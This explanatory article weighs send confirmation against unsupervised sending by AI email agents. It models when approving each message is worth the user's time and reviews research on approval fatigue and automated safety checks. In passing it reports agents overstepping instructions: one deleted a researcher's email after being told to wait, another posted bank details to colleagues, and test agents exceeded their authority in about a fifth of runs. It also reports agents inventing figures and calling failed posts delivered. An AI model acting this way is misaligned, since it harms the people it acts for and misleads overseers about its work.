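# Why users and vendors let AI agents send messages without approval

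## What send confirmation is and which agents use it

Send confirmation is a step in which the user of an AI agent must approve a specific message and its recipients before the agent sends it. An AI agent is a program built on a large language model that can act in other software, such as by searching a mailbox, filling in a web form or sending an email. Outreach, meaning the messages an agent sends to other people on the user's behalf, has usually required send confirmation, but during 2026 users and vendors increasingly dropped the step. In late October Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant, began making an automated check the default in most Claude apps, which lets an email go out before the user has seen it. The evidence on why users and vendors dropped send confirmation, and on what harm this does, is uneven. Most of the firm numbers come from agents that write software, and most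 of the reported damage comes from single cases.

An unsupervised send is a message that an agent sends without a person reading it first. Whether an agent sends a message this way depends more on how the vendor and the user have set it up than on the request.

### One reply under five arrangements

Suppose a landlord emails a tenant to ask whether a plumber can come on Thursday morning. The tenant types "reply to the landlord" to an agent that has access to her mailbox. The agent finds the thread, checks her calendar and writes that Thursday from nine is fine.

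In a draft-only design, the agent cannot send anything. The reply waits in the thread until the tenant opens it, corrects it if necessary and presses send herself. Until then, she can change or discard it before the landlord sees it. The weakness is that the landlord gets no reply if she forgets about the draft. The email company Superhuman sells an assistant of this type and promises on its *Email Assistant* page that nothing goes out without the user's approval.

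Send confirmation in the strict sense means that the user approves each message. The agent can send, but it first stops and shows the tenant what it is about to do. In ChatGPT, this is a card that describes the app and the proposed action. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, the reviewer clicked "Details" to see the exact email, then "Allow", and the email arrived seconds later. A user could presumably click "Allow" straight away, so approval gives the tenant the chance to read the reply but doesn't ensure that she does. She can change or cancel the message until she approves it, and after that she has a few seconds at best to do so.

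Standing permission is a one-time approval that covers later sends. The tenant approves the reply about the plumber and picks "Always allow", and next week the agent answers the landlord, and perhaps her employer, without anyone reading the messages first. The scope of the permission differs by product. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, "Always allow" applies to supported future actions on a personal account that the user has explicitly connected. OpenAI does not offer it for actions that need an additional safety review, which may include sending an email, so the option may not appear for every email. In the browser extension Claude in Chrome, the permission applies to a website. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists the actions that still require explicit approval on a site the user has always allowed: downloading a file, entering potentially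 sensitive information and granting authorizations. Sending a message is not on that list, so a tenant who always allows her webmail site appears to have approved her future emails too. She can revoke the permission later, but that does not undo messages already sent.

With an automated check, a separate model reviews the agent's action and allows or blocks it in place of the user. Anthropic calls this setting Auto mode. For a connected Gmail account, Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* says Claude can then send, reply and forward without asking, unless the check flags the action as risky or the user's organization requires approval. Anthropic adds that the check can miss risky actions. In the Chrome extension, Anthropic says the review looks for risks such as data exfiltration (private information going somewhere it should not) and prompt injection (text planted in an email or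 web page to hijack the agent). After a block, the agent tries a safer route or asks the user, and after repeated blocks it goes back to asking about every step. Because these checks mostly guard against attacks and leaks, they would probably let through a reply that accepts Thursday when the tenant will be away that day. No person would have reviewed the message before it was sent, and the tenant would find out from her Sent folder.

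The last arrangement has no check. Claude in Chrome has a mode called "Skip all approvals", in which the agent does not pause and nothing reviews its actions automatically, though a few steps, such as granting authorizations, still need explicit permission. Anthropic recommends it only to users who completely trust everything involved in the task. In this mode, the landlord is the first person to read the reply. The tenant can undo just as much as she could if the message had passed an automated check, but there was no check that could have stopped a bad message.

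Few vendors recommend going that far with email. Nylas, which sells email tools to developers, publishes a recipe for an agent that sends from the user's mailbox without a person checking, and most of the recipe concerns limits. Nylas says the change takes little code but has large consequences, and it adds five guardrails that apply before the model's reply reaches the recipient. It recommends the design for order confirmations, scheduling acknowledgements and routine status replies, and rules out anything that commits a company to money, contracts or legal positions. By that standard, the agent could reply about the plumber's visit but not to the same landlord's question about renewing the lease, even in the same thread.

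### Inbox-zero agents, general assistants and always-on agents

An inbox-zero agent clears the user's inbox by sorting, answering and archiving mail. Superhuman's assistant is one, and so is another recipe from Nylas, in which the user edits, approves or skips each draft in a queue and the agent sends only what the user has approved. Nylas requires this approval even when a draft is obviously fine. Mail Agent, an add-on for Google's office software, lets the user choose between automatic replies and drafts for approval in each scenario. Approving a queue takes time, but the user has sat down to do email anyway.

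General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can send messages once the user connects an account. Work, an agent from the French AI company Mistral, stops for approval before any action that creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes something, according to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*. A person who asked a general assistant for a reply is usually still in the chat when the approval card appears, so waiting is little trouble.

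An always-on agent keeps running and acts without a new request each time. Three large vendors have one. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes dots as agents that take on ongoing responsibility across the apps a user connects, each with its own computer. Meta launched Muse in September 2026. In the Associated Press article *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, Ortutay (2026) explained that an agent can in theory handle a whole exchange, from receiving a coworker's message to sending the answer. Ortutay also quoted Mark Zuckerberg's prediction that everyone's agent "will work 24/7 on your behalf". Anthropic's *Claude Duet* page advertises an agent that keeps working while the user is away.

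Waiting for approval limits this last group most, because the agent's selling point is that it works when the user does not. Suppose the landlord writes at 11:30 p.m. that the plumber's only remaining slot is at 8 a.m. A general assistant would do nothing until somebody asked. An always-on agent could have an answer ready within a minute, but send confirmation would hold it until the tenant wakes up, possibly after the slot has gone.

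Delays also add up when one step depends on another. Suppose a task sends three messages in sequence, each needing approval, and the user checks the agent's requests every two hours but doesn't stay to see the next one. The first message waits an hour on average and the other two nearly two hours each, so a task that needs a few minutes of computing takes about five hours. In ChatGPT, a task triggered by a new Gmail message pauses at any action that needs approval until the user has reviewed it, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*. Some approvals have a deadline. In the sample conversation on the Duet page, a request to approve a $640 permit fee expires in eight minutes.

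Vendors of always-on agents have responded by mixing arrangements. Schenck (2026) reported in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* that Muse draws up a plan and carries it out once the user has authorized it, while a second agent, Sentinel, helps ensure that it does nothing online that the user has not approved. OpenAI gives dots "Custom Rules" and a separate check before they act. Duet, in Anthropic's phrase, waits for the user's ok "when it matters", and the sample conversation gives some idea of when that is. When the user tells Duet to send a pitch deck to an investor, it drafts the email and asks, "Send from you?" Earlier, it reports having asked the county for an inspection date, and the sample shows no separate approval for that request. This marketing example is weak evidence of how Duet behaves, but it shows both arrangements in one agent.

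The categories also overlap in use. The technology columnist M.G. Siegler writes in *Blame My AI Agent* (2026) that he runs Muse, dots and Duet side by side, mainly to keep on top of email. He lets them decide what deserves his attention but rejects every reply they draft.

### Defaults, requests and enforced rules

A default is the setting a user gets without choosing one, so unlike an option users must turn on, it also affects people who never open the settings. Claude's Gmail connection asks before each send by default outside Auto mode. A user in Auto mode can restore the confirmation by switching to Manual or, where the option is available, by setting the tool to "Always ask". In the newer side panel of Claude in Chrome, Auto mode is the default. The statement "Claude lets emails go out without approval" is therefore true but leaves out how the defaults differ. ChatGPT has an "Allow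 all actions" setting, but OpenAI leaves it out of the standard account-wide menu and offers it only for some individual apps or accounts, so it affects only users who seek it out.

It also matters who started the message. A user who tells an agent to reply to the landlord has already decided to send a reply and to whom, so only the wording and the facts are left to check. In 9to5Google's description of Claude's Gmail feature, the user asks for a reply to a thread, and Claude drafts and sends it. When an incoming email triggers the agent, or an always-on agent comes across an unanswered thread, the user may not have decided that any message should go out. The user then first learns of the message from the send confirmation. Removing confirmation therefore takes away more when the agent started the message, because the user loses the decision to write at all and not just a chance to proofread.

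Finally, a rule about sending can be enforced by software or just typed into a chat. A draft-only agent cannot send, however badly the model misreads a request. AgentMail, another supplier of email tools for agents, builds the same protection into an agent that can send. In its example, the model writes the replies, but ordinary application code selects the ones that need human review and saves them as drafts. An instruction such as "don't send anything until I say so" is only more text for the model to take into account. It usually works, but it can be lost when the agent condenses a long session to fit its working memory. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) gives this as the likely reason an agent began deleting the email of the Meta researcher Summer Yue after she had told it to wait. The same article reports a test by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie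 Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority users had given them in 19.2 percent of runs. That figure comes from test scenarios and doesn't estimate how often email agents send messages against instructions, but it is far too high for anyone to rely on a typed instruction to prevent sending.

One incident involved both kinds of rule. Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, set up an agent to report on his personal bank accounts every month. According to the retelling in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026), Mac gave the agent read-only access to the accounts and told it to report only to him, in a group chat called "My Personal Exec Team". On its first run, the agent posted his balance, savings and largest expenses in a company Slack channel called "Exec-team". The read-only limit held and the agent moved no money, but it did not follow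 the instruction about where to report. Mac had connected his work Slack to one of his agents, and all of them shared the same connections, so no software stopped the agent from posting the report to his colleagues. Mac had asked for the report and only the recipients were wrong, which is the kind of error that send confirmation is meant to catch by covering recipients as well as wording.

An automated check falls somewhere between the two. The software stops any action the check blocks, even if the agent forgets an instruction. But whether the check blocks a particular email depends on a model's judgment, which can be wrong.

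### Why a sent message is hard to take back

A user can undo much of what an agent does to their own files and mail. They can move an archived email back to the inbox, delete a mistaken calendar entry or restore an earlier version of a document. But once the agent sends an email, the recipient has a copy that the user does not control.

Gmail's "Undo" button works by delaying the send. Gmail holds each message for five seconds by default, and users can extend this to at most 30 (Levine, 2023, *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*). After that, the email cannot be recalled, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*. The button may also be missing outside Gmail's web version, according to the University of Alaska's *Undo Send in Gmail*, and this limit could well apply to mail an agent sends through its own connection. The delay helps only a user who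 is watching, and users let agents send unsupervised so that they can do something else. Some messaging apps let people delete a text after delivery, but the recipient may already have read it.

A sent message also speaks for the user. The landlord sees the tenant's name and address on the reply and will hold her to it, whether she wrote it, skimmed it or never saw it. This puts Siegler off, because he wants to know what an agent is telling people "in my name" and what he might be signing up for. He also finds reviewing the drafts tedious, so for now he writes his own email. In *EqualAI CEO*, a commentary for Fortune, Miriam Vogel (2026) raises the same worry about assistants that act in a person's name and argues that agents need permission rules before they act. Anthropic's guide to its Chrome extension lists "messages sent as you" with money and important files as work where users should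 stay close or consider going back to manual approval, though the extension's newer side panel starts in Auto mode.

An agent's mistakes also affect people other than its user. If the agent accepts the wrong Thursday, the plumber arrives at a locked door and the landlord may have to pay for the visit. If it forwards a thread to the wrong address, everyone who wrote in that thread loses some privacy. None of these people chose the agent or its settings, and none were asked to approve the message. A tenant who turns off send confirmation because the time saved outweighs the occasional mistake may be right about her own time and her own mistakes, but her calculation leaves out the plumber's wasted morning unless she deliberately includes it.

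## When approving each message is worth the user's time

Send confirmation costs the user a little time on every message and prevents a loss only when the draft was bad and the user noticed. It pays when

p × c × D > k

Here p is the chance that a draft is bad, c is the share of bad drafts the user stops, D is the average damage a bad message does once sent, and k is the value of the time spent checking one draft. A bad draft may contain a wrong fact, go to the wrong person, or be a message that should not be sent at all. Approval is worth the time if D is greater than the break-even figure, k / (p × c).

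Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research assistant from the late 1990s that applied this reasoning to email. LookOut estimated from an open email how likely the user was to want a calendar appointment. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was middling and went ahead when it was high. Asking is best in the middle range because an unwanted question does less harm than an unwanted action, and a question before a wanted action only wastes time. Users could easily fix LookOut's mistakes by closing a calendar window or correcting an appointment. A wrong email does more damage, so an agent should be much surer that the user wants an email sent before sending it without asking.

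### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent drafts 40 messages a day, the user takes 15 seconds to check each one, and her time is worth $60 an hour. Each check then costs $0.25, and a day of checking takes ten minutes and costs $10. Suppose also that one draft in 500 is bad, or about one every twelve or thirteen days.

With a catch rate of 80 percent, which assumes an attentive reader, the break-even damage is $0.25 ÷ (0.002 × 0.8), or about $156. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which paid testers caught 13.6 percent of dangerous coding commands. At that rate, the break-even damage rises to about $919. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who approved an agent's actions one at a time let through 96 of the 238 actions that overstepped its authority.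 They caught about 60 percent, which makes the break-even damage about $209.

If the agent's typical mistake is to accept the wrong Thursday for the plumber, the damage to the tenant is probably below all three figures, so approving each message is probably not worth her time. Approval is worth it if the typical mistake is agreeing to another year's lease, because that damage is above all three. If the damage is between $156 and $919, the answer depends on how reliably she catches mistakes when she reads the messages.

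Whether approval is worth the time also depends on the mistake. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents in simulated workspaces, describes agents that removed budget figures from a confidential email but still sent it to outside recipients. A user could catch that by checking the address line. Another agent wrote a financial summary with invented figures, including a cash reserve that would last 13.5 months. Catching that would require opening the source documents, which takes far longer than 15 seconds. Two models failed to open a direct message to a colleague, posted the text in the wrong channel and reported it as delivered. Approval beforehand would not have helped, because the mistake happened when the agent posted the message.

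The user can also vary the 15 seconds she spends on each message. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search with diminishing returns, in which the chance of finding an error within V seconds is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If κ is ten seconds, 15 seconds of reading catches about 78 percent of errors. Under the paper's formula for the best checking time, leaving out the cost of fixing the draft, the same user should not read a message at all if a bad one costs less than about $83, but should read for about 18 seconds if it costs $500 and about 41 seconds if it costs $5,000. Spending the same time on every message therefore wastes time on low-stakes messages and misses too many errors in high-stakes ones.

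A better approval screen could make checking faster. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster. They also became more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. If a similar display cut the time to check an email from 15 seconds to 10, the $156 threshold would fall to about $104.

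### When an automated check has already looked

If an automated check already reviews every message, the user's approval helps only when the user would stop a bad message that the check would let through. In Anthropic's coding study, that happened with 6 of 1,053 dangerous commands. If approval catches the same share of bad messages, the break-even damage rises to about $21,900. Approving most personal mail would then waste the user's time.

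But both borrowed figures, the 13.6 percent and the 6 in 1,053, come from coding commands. The testers faced clearly dangerous commands, the kind Anthropic built the check to block. The check would probably miss a reply that accepts the wrong Thursday. If it catches none of these ordinary mistakes, the user's approval is worth as much as it was without the check, and the threshold stays at $156 or $919. The $21,900 figure is therefore more plausible for a message that leaks a password than for one that gets a date wrong. It isn't a reliable general threshold for email until someone has measured what such checks catch in email.

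### Why people catch less as agents improve

The formula treats p and c as independent, but research on automation suggests that c falls when p does. The usual explanation is automation complacency, which means that people who supervise a system that nearly always works stop checking it properly. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), this happens when other tasks compete for the person's attention, as they do when someone hands over her email to get on with other work. The review found complacency in both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it.

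In visual search experiments, people look for a target among distractors, and they miss it more often when it is rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of 40 percent or more among untrained people when a target appears in 10 percent of trials or fewer. It gives rates as high as 30 percent for radiologists and 95 percent for baggage screeners, in fields where a target may be present in only 0.3 percent of cases, close to the 1 in 500 of the worked example.

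Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that when targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from distractors did not reliably change. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the misses to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. The cause matters when designing an approval card, because highlighting the date might help a user whose mind has wandered but would do less for one who sees the odd date and assumes the agent must be right.

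The effect may be weaker for email, since reading a reply differs from searching an image. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they were correct, and an email user seldom finds out that quickly. They also found signs of publication bias. Still, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and notes that it also affects trained radiologists and airport screeners.

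Some of the decline in checking is sensible, because each minute of checking prevents less damage when errors are rarer. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which people have less reason to make an effort as an AI becomes more accurate. In Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters, described by Harvard's D3 Institute, those who knew their AI was about 75 percent accurate outperformed those whose AI was about 85 percent accurate, because they spent longer on each application and checked its claims. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that keeping people vigilant costs employers more as AI errors become rarer, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

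A user who overrates the agent checks its messages too little. Suppose a bad message costs $5,000, and the user believes that one draft in 5,000 is bad when the true rate is one in 500. Under Lijo's model, she reads for 18 seconds instead of 41, which saves her 38 cents a message but adds $1.50 in expected damage. Lijo tested this prediction on AI reviewers, which is only indirect evidence about people. A reviewer told that the drafting model erred one-tenth as often as it did checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief than when told the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when told the true rate.

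Users' complacency can cancel much of an agent's improvement. Suppose an agent goes from one bad draft in 50 to one in 500, while the user goes from catching 80 percent of bad drafts to catching 13.6 percent. Bad messages that reach recipients then fall from one in 250 to about one in 580. The agent writes bad drafts a tenth as often, but the rate of bad messages sent falls by only a little more than half. Dropping approval would then raise that rate only to one in 500.

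### Why a clean trial misleads

A cautious user might approve each message for two weeks, then stop if every draft was fine. Nylas similarly advises developers to run an agent in draft-only mode for at least 14 days before letting it send email by itself, and to consider it not ready if even one draft is wrong.

At 40 messages a day, that run contains 560 drafts. The agent in the worked example, which writes one bad draft in 500, would pass only if none of the 560 were bad, and the chance of that is (1 − 1/500)^560, or about 33 percent. A good agent, with one bad draft in 2,000, would still fail about a quarter of the time.

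Even if the user finds no errors in 560 drafts, the true error rate could still be fairly high. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained to surgeons who had reported operations without complications that an event that has not occurred in n cases could still have a true rate as high as 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. For 560 drafts, that is about 1 in 187. At that rate, approval that catches 80 percent of bad messages would be worth the user's time whenever a bad message cost more than about $58. To rule out a rate above 1 in 500, the user would need about 1,500 drafts without an error, or more than five weeks of mail.

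This calculation also assumes that the user notices every bad draft during the trial. If the agent makes one error in 500 drafts and she catches only 13.6 percent of the errors, the chance that she finds nothing wrong in 560 drafts is about 86 percent. An inattentive user can therefore get a clean record from an unreliable agent, which gives her a reason to stop checking.

The 1 in 187 is an upper limit, not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and recommends taking prior knowledge into account. If a user had seen one bad draft in 500 before the trial, another 560 clean drafts would lower the estimate to about 1 in 1,060. That is a better number for the formula if the earlier drafts came from a similar agent handling similar mail. If the vendor replaces the underlying model, both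 the trial and the earlier experience become weaker evidence.

### Rare losses and clustered errors

D is an average, and a few disasters can account for most of it. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 bad messages cost $20 each and the other costs $1 million. The average is then about $1,020, which justifies approval even if the user catches only 13.6 percent of errors, provided the user is as likely to catch the disaster as any other error. But at 40 messages a day, with one bad draft in 500, the million-dollar message comes up about once every 34 years. Nearly every user would learn from experience that mistakes cost $20 and that approval is not worth it. A vendor with a million such users would see about 80 of these disasters a day.

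Users who approve each message may catch a much smaller share of disastrous errors than of other errors. In February 2022, an official at the UK Ministry of Defence emailed a spreadsheet to a trusted contact outside the ministry, thinking it held a limited set of data. The National Audit Office's *The Afghanistan Response Route* (2025) reports that it contained details of about 18,700 Afghans who had applied for resettlement or related help, and that the ministry estimated the cost of resettling people as a direct result at around £850 million. The office's *Investigation into the Afghan resettlement schemes* (2026) reports that the estimated number of people eligible because of the breach has since fallen from 7,355 to 4,926, mainly because the ministry found that many qualified under another scheme. A person sent this email, not an agent, but an approval card showing the same recipient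 and file name would probably not have prevented the breach, because the extra data was not evident to the sender.

A separate breach at the ministry was easier to spot because the mistake was visible in the address line. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, fined the ministry £350,000 over emails that revealed Afghan applicants' addresses to each other by putting them in the "to" field instead of "bcc". Approval is therefore more useful against large losses that the user can spot by reading the message. For other dangers, it may be better to limit what the agent can do. Nylas recommends a list of permitted recipients and a starting cap of 50 messages an hour, both enforced outside the model. These limits take no time per message and work even when the user is not paying attention.

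Errors may also cluster in certain kinds of mail. Suppose 36 of the 40 daily messages are routine, and one in 4,500 of those is bad. The other four belong to unfamiliar threads, where one in 56 is bad. The overall rate is still about 1 in 500. With an 80 percent catch rate, approving the routine messages is worthwhile only if a bad one costs more than about $1,400, but the threshold for the unfamiliar ones is $17.50. Those four messages contain about 90 percent of the errors, and checking them takes one minute a day. Bastani and Cachon likewise conclude that oversight is cheaper when people can tell where an AI is likely to fail.

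Picking out the four unfamiliar messages each day is difficult. Ordinary software can flag a new correspondent or an attachment, but an agent that has misunderstood a thread may also misjudge how routine the thread is. A two-week trial doesn't help much, because it would include only 56 unfamiliar messages. Even if all of them were fine, the true error rate could still be about 1 in 19.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for selective checking. It presents a model for deciding when an agent should stop for confirmation during a long task. Of 48 participants, 81 percent preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and the checks reduced task completion time by 13.54 percent. In earlier interviews, one participant said they would rather do the work themselves than check every step. But the model minimizes time and assumes that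 users can correct a bad step and redo what followed. A sent email cannot be undone, so a check after sending comes too late.

### Harm to recipients

Lijo points out that other people often bear the cost of an error that slips through, and counting that cost can reverse the answer. Suppose the wrong Thursday costs the tenant $20 in apologies and trouble, and costs the landlord and the plumber a combined $200. With an 80 percent catch rate, approval is worth the tenant's time if an error costs more than $156. She should therefore drop approval if she counts only her own $20, but keep it if she counts the full $220.

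Some of the harm to others comes back to the tenant. The landlord may send her the bill or stop trusting her replies, and either would add to the damage she counts. But this happens only if people discover the mistake and trace it to her. The ministry did not learn that its spreadsheet had leaked until 18 months after the email, when someone posted details from the spreadsheet on Facebook. The people in a forwarded thread may never learn that an agent shared their messages. A vendor competing for the tenant's subscription also has little reason to count other people's losses.

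Recipients also gain from unsupervised sending when it gets them a faster answer. A landlord who receives ten prompt, correct replies and one with a mistake may still be better off than if each had waited for approval. So considering other people's interests does not always favor approval, though it clearly does when a message exposes something private, since a quick reply does not make up for that.

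### The value of an immediate reply

The 15-second estimate leaves out the time a message spends waiting for approval. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) counts separate costs for interrupting a person, for the time taken to answer and for each period the task remains unfinished, with the last cost higher for urgent tasks. If a reply waits an hour and the delay costs $2, the total cost of checking rises from $0.25 to $2.25. At an 80 percent catch rate, the break-even damage rises from $156 to about $1,400. Reviewing drafts in batches reduces interruptions but makes each message wait longer.

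Delay accounts for nearly all the cost of approving the late-night message about the plumber's last slot. If waiting until morning means losing a slot worth $100, approval is worthwhile only if a bad reply would cost more than about $62,700. The tenant should let the agent answer unless she has reason to think this reply is much likelier than 1 in 500 to be wrong. In his analysis of LookOut, Horvitz similarly argues that an assistant should act at a lower level of certainty when the user is rushed, because failing to act then does more harm.

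Most email can wait until morning, so this argument supports an exception for urgent replies better than it supports unsupervised sending in general. But if urgency alone lets a reply skip approval, a scammer can invent a deadline to get a reply that the user hasn't reviewed.

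## How people behave when asked to approve an agent's actions

Whether send confirmation is worth the user's time depends heavily on the catch rate, which depends on how people respond to prompts. The largest records of this come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. Until Anthropic changed the default in August 2026, Claude Code normally asked before changing a file or running a command (a line of text that makes the computer do something, such as install a program or delete a folder).

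### Usage records from Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of prompts asking them to approve an agent's actions. In August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97 percent. It attributes the high rate to approval fatigue, in which people who have clicked "approve" many times stop looking closely at what they are approving.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user approves 97 of them. Anthropic agrees that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks the rate is high enough to suggest that many users approve by reflex. The rise from 93 to 97 percent is also hard to interpret, because the agent may have improved or the mix of users may have changed.

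Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them, a far higher share than for commands. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they read plans more closely. That is plausible, but users can also reject a faultless plan because they prefer another approach, whereas a command is usually a technical step towards something they have already agreed to. An email draft is like a plan in that users have opinions about its wording and its promises, but a reply they have just asked for can also feel like a step they have already approved.

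As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of people who used Claude Code from the command line had given it standing permission to run some commands without asking. Anthropic counted 5 percent who allowed any command and another 43 percent who allowed programs such as Python, which is nearly as broad a permission because those programs can run almost any code. Some of these users may have thought they were approving something narrower, as a tenant might when she chooses to always allow her webmail site.

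Anthropic also reports that 62 percent of users had either used the mode that bypasses prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. That figure includes people who clicked only once, so the share of interactive sessions that started with prompts off, 25 percent, is a better guide to everyday practice.

The number of prompts seems to be a large part of why people approve actions without reviewing them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) classifies 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that the user's review, or lack of it, was a factor in 105. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, in some cases because the user would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to judge the action. Both problems should be milder with email, because forty drafts a day is far fewer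 than hundreds of prompts a session, and most people can read an email more easily than a line of code.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent that they skim them and 20.6 percent that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee said that stopping to review defeats the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

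Before AI agents, research on phone permissions found that few people read or understood the screens that asked for access, and studies of security warnings found that people pay less attention to a warning they have seen many times. But *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) also cites research showing that the effectiveness of browser warnings depends strongly on their design. Poor results with one kind of prompt therefore don't prove that every prompt will fail.

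Other vendors describe the same problem. Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. They cite this as a reason for the coding tool Cursor's automated check, but give no measurements. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the search company Perplexity both call approval fatigue a core weakness of confirmation prompts. This agreement adds little to the evidence, because the vendors sell agents that are more useful when they stop less often for approval.

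### From approving to monitoring

Users who stop approving each action may still supervise the agent by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users who had completed fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5 percent of turns, where a turn is the agent's work between a user's message and its next stop. More experienced users interrupted it in about 9 percent.

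Anthropic concludes that people move from approving actions in advance to monitoring the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. Interruptions did not fall as users gained experience, which suggests that experienced users had not simply stopped caring. A new user who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, because she can stop the agent at the next prompt.

The data fit this account but don't establish it. People who dislike working with an agent may give up long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users approve each step partly because the default requires it. Interruptions are also a rough measure of vigilance. In a sample of 500,000, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent of cases, and because Claude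 was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons, they step in to inform or correct the agent in about 3 percent of turns. Within Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025.

Monitoring suits software because developers can usually undo a mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise, since people can test, compare and review it before release. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer.

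When an agent's task is to send a message, the step that completes the task is also the one that can't be undone. If a tenant's agent accepts the wrong Thursday, she will usually notice too late to stop the reply. Monitoring still has some value. If the agent is inviting 50 people to a party and she notices the wrong date after the third invitation, she can stop the other 47. She can also send a quick correction. But she can stop a single email only before it is sent, and the only reliable way to give her that chance is to make the agent wait.

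Monitoring also requires someone to watch. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, most of the 12 participants in the first study wanted to leave the agent running, do something else and review the results later. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who did watch an agent use web pages focused on the path it had chosen. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and they often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly.

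Even an attentive user may miss an agent's mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily found faults that made a test fail, but when faulty code passed the available checks, they often missed the fault and remained confident in the result. An email reply with the wrong date is like the second kind of fault, because the email program reports a successful delivery whether or not the date is right.

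Questions from the agent can fill part of this gap. In Claude Code, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A question such as "Are you home on Thursday?" would prevent the tenant's problem before the agent wrote a draft. But Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moment.

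### The study of 1,053 paid testers

Usage records don't show how many of the approved actions were bad. To measure that, Anthropic paid a research vendor to run an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, because only the text on the screen had changed.

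The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. With this many testers, sampling error puts the testers' refusal rate between about 12 and 16 percent, so it can't explain the gap.

Of the 1,053 harmful commands, the check blocked 800 that a tester approved, a tester refused 6 that the check missed, both caught 137 and neither caught 110. Adding the testers' 6 would have raised the check's catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, accepted that a check is better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11 percent of the harmful actions.

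Testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's catch rate stayed flat. In the worked example, a catch rate of 5 percent would raise the break-even damage to $2,500. The decline in testers' catch rate is the most direct measurement of approval fatigue in Anthropic's data, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random, which weakens the evidence. If the moment wasn't random, testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

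Fatigue within a session explains only a small part of the testers' failure to catch dangerous commands, because they missed about 83 percent of them early on. Some may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their normal work. Others may not have recognized the danger, or may not have cared what happened to a test machine. If fatigue were the main problem, an email user who gets only a few prompts a day should do fairly well. Fewer prompts will help less if people habitually approve whatever an agent proposes.

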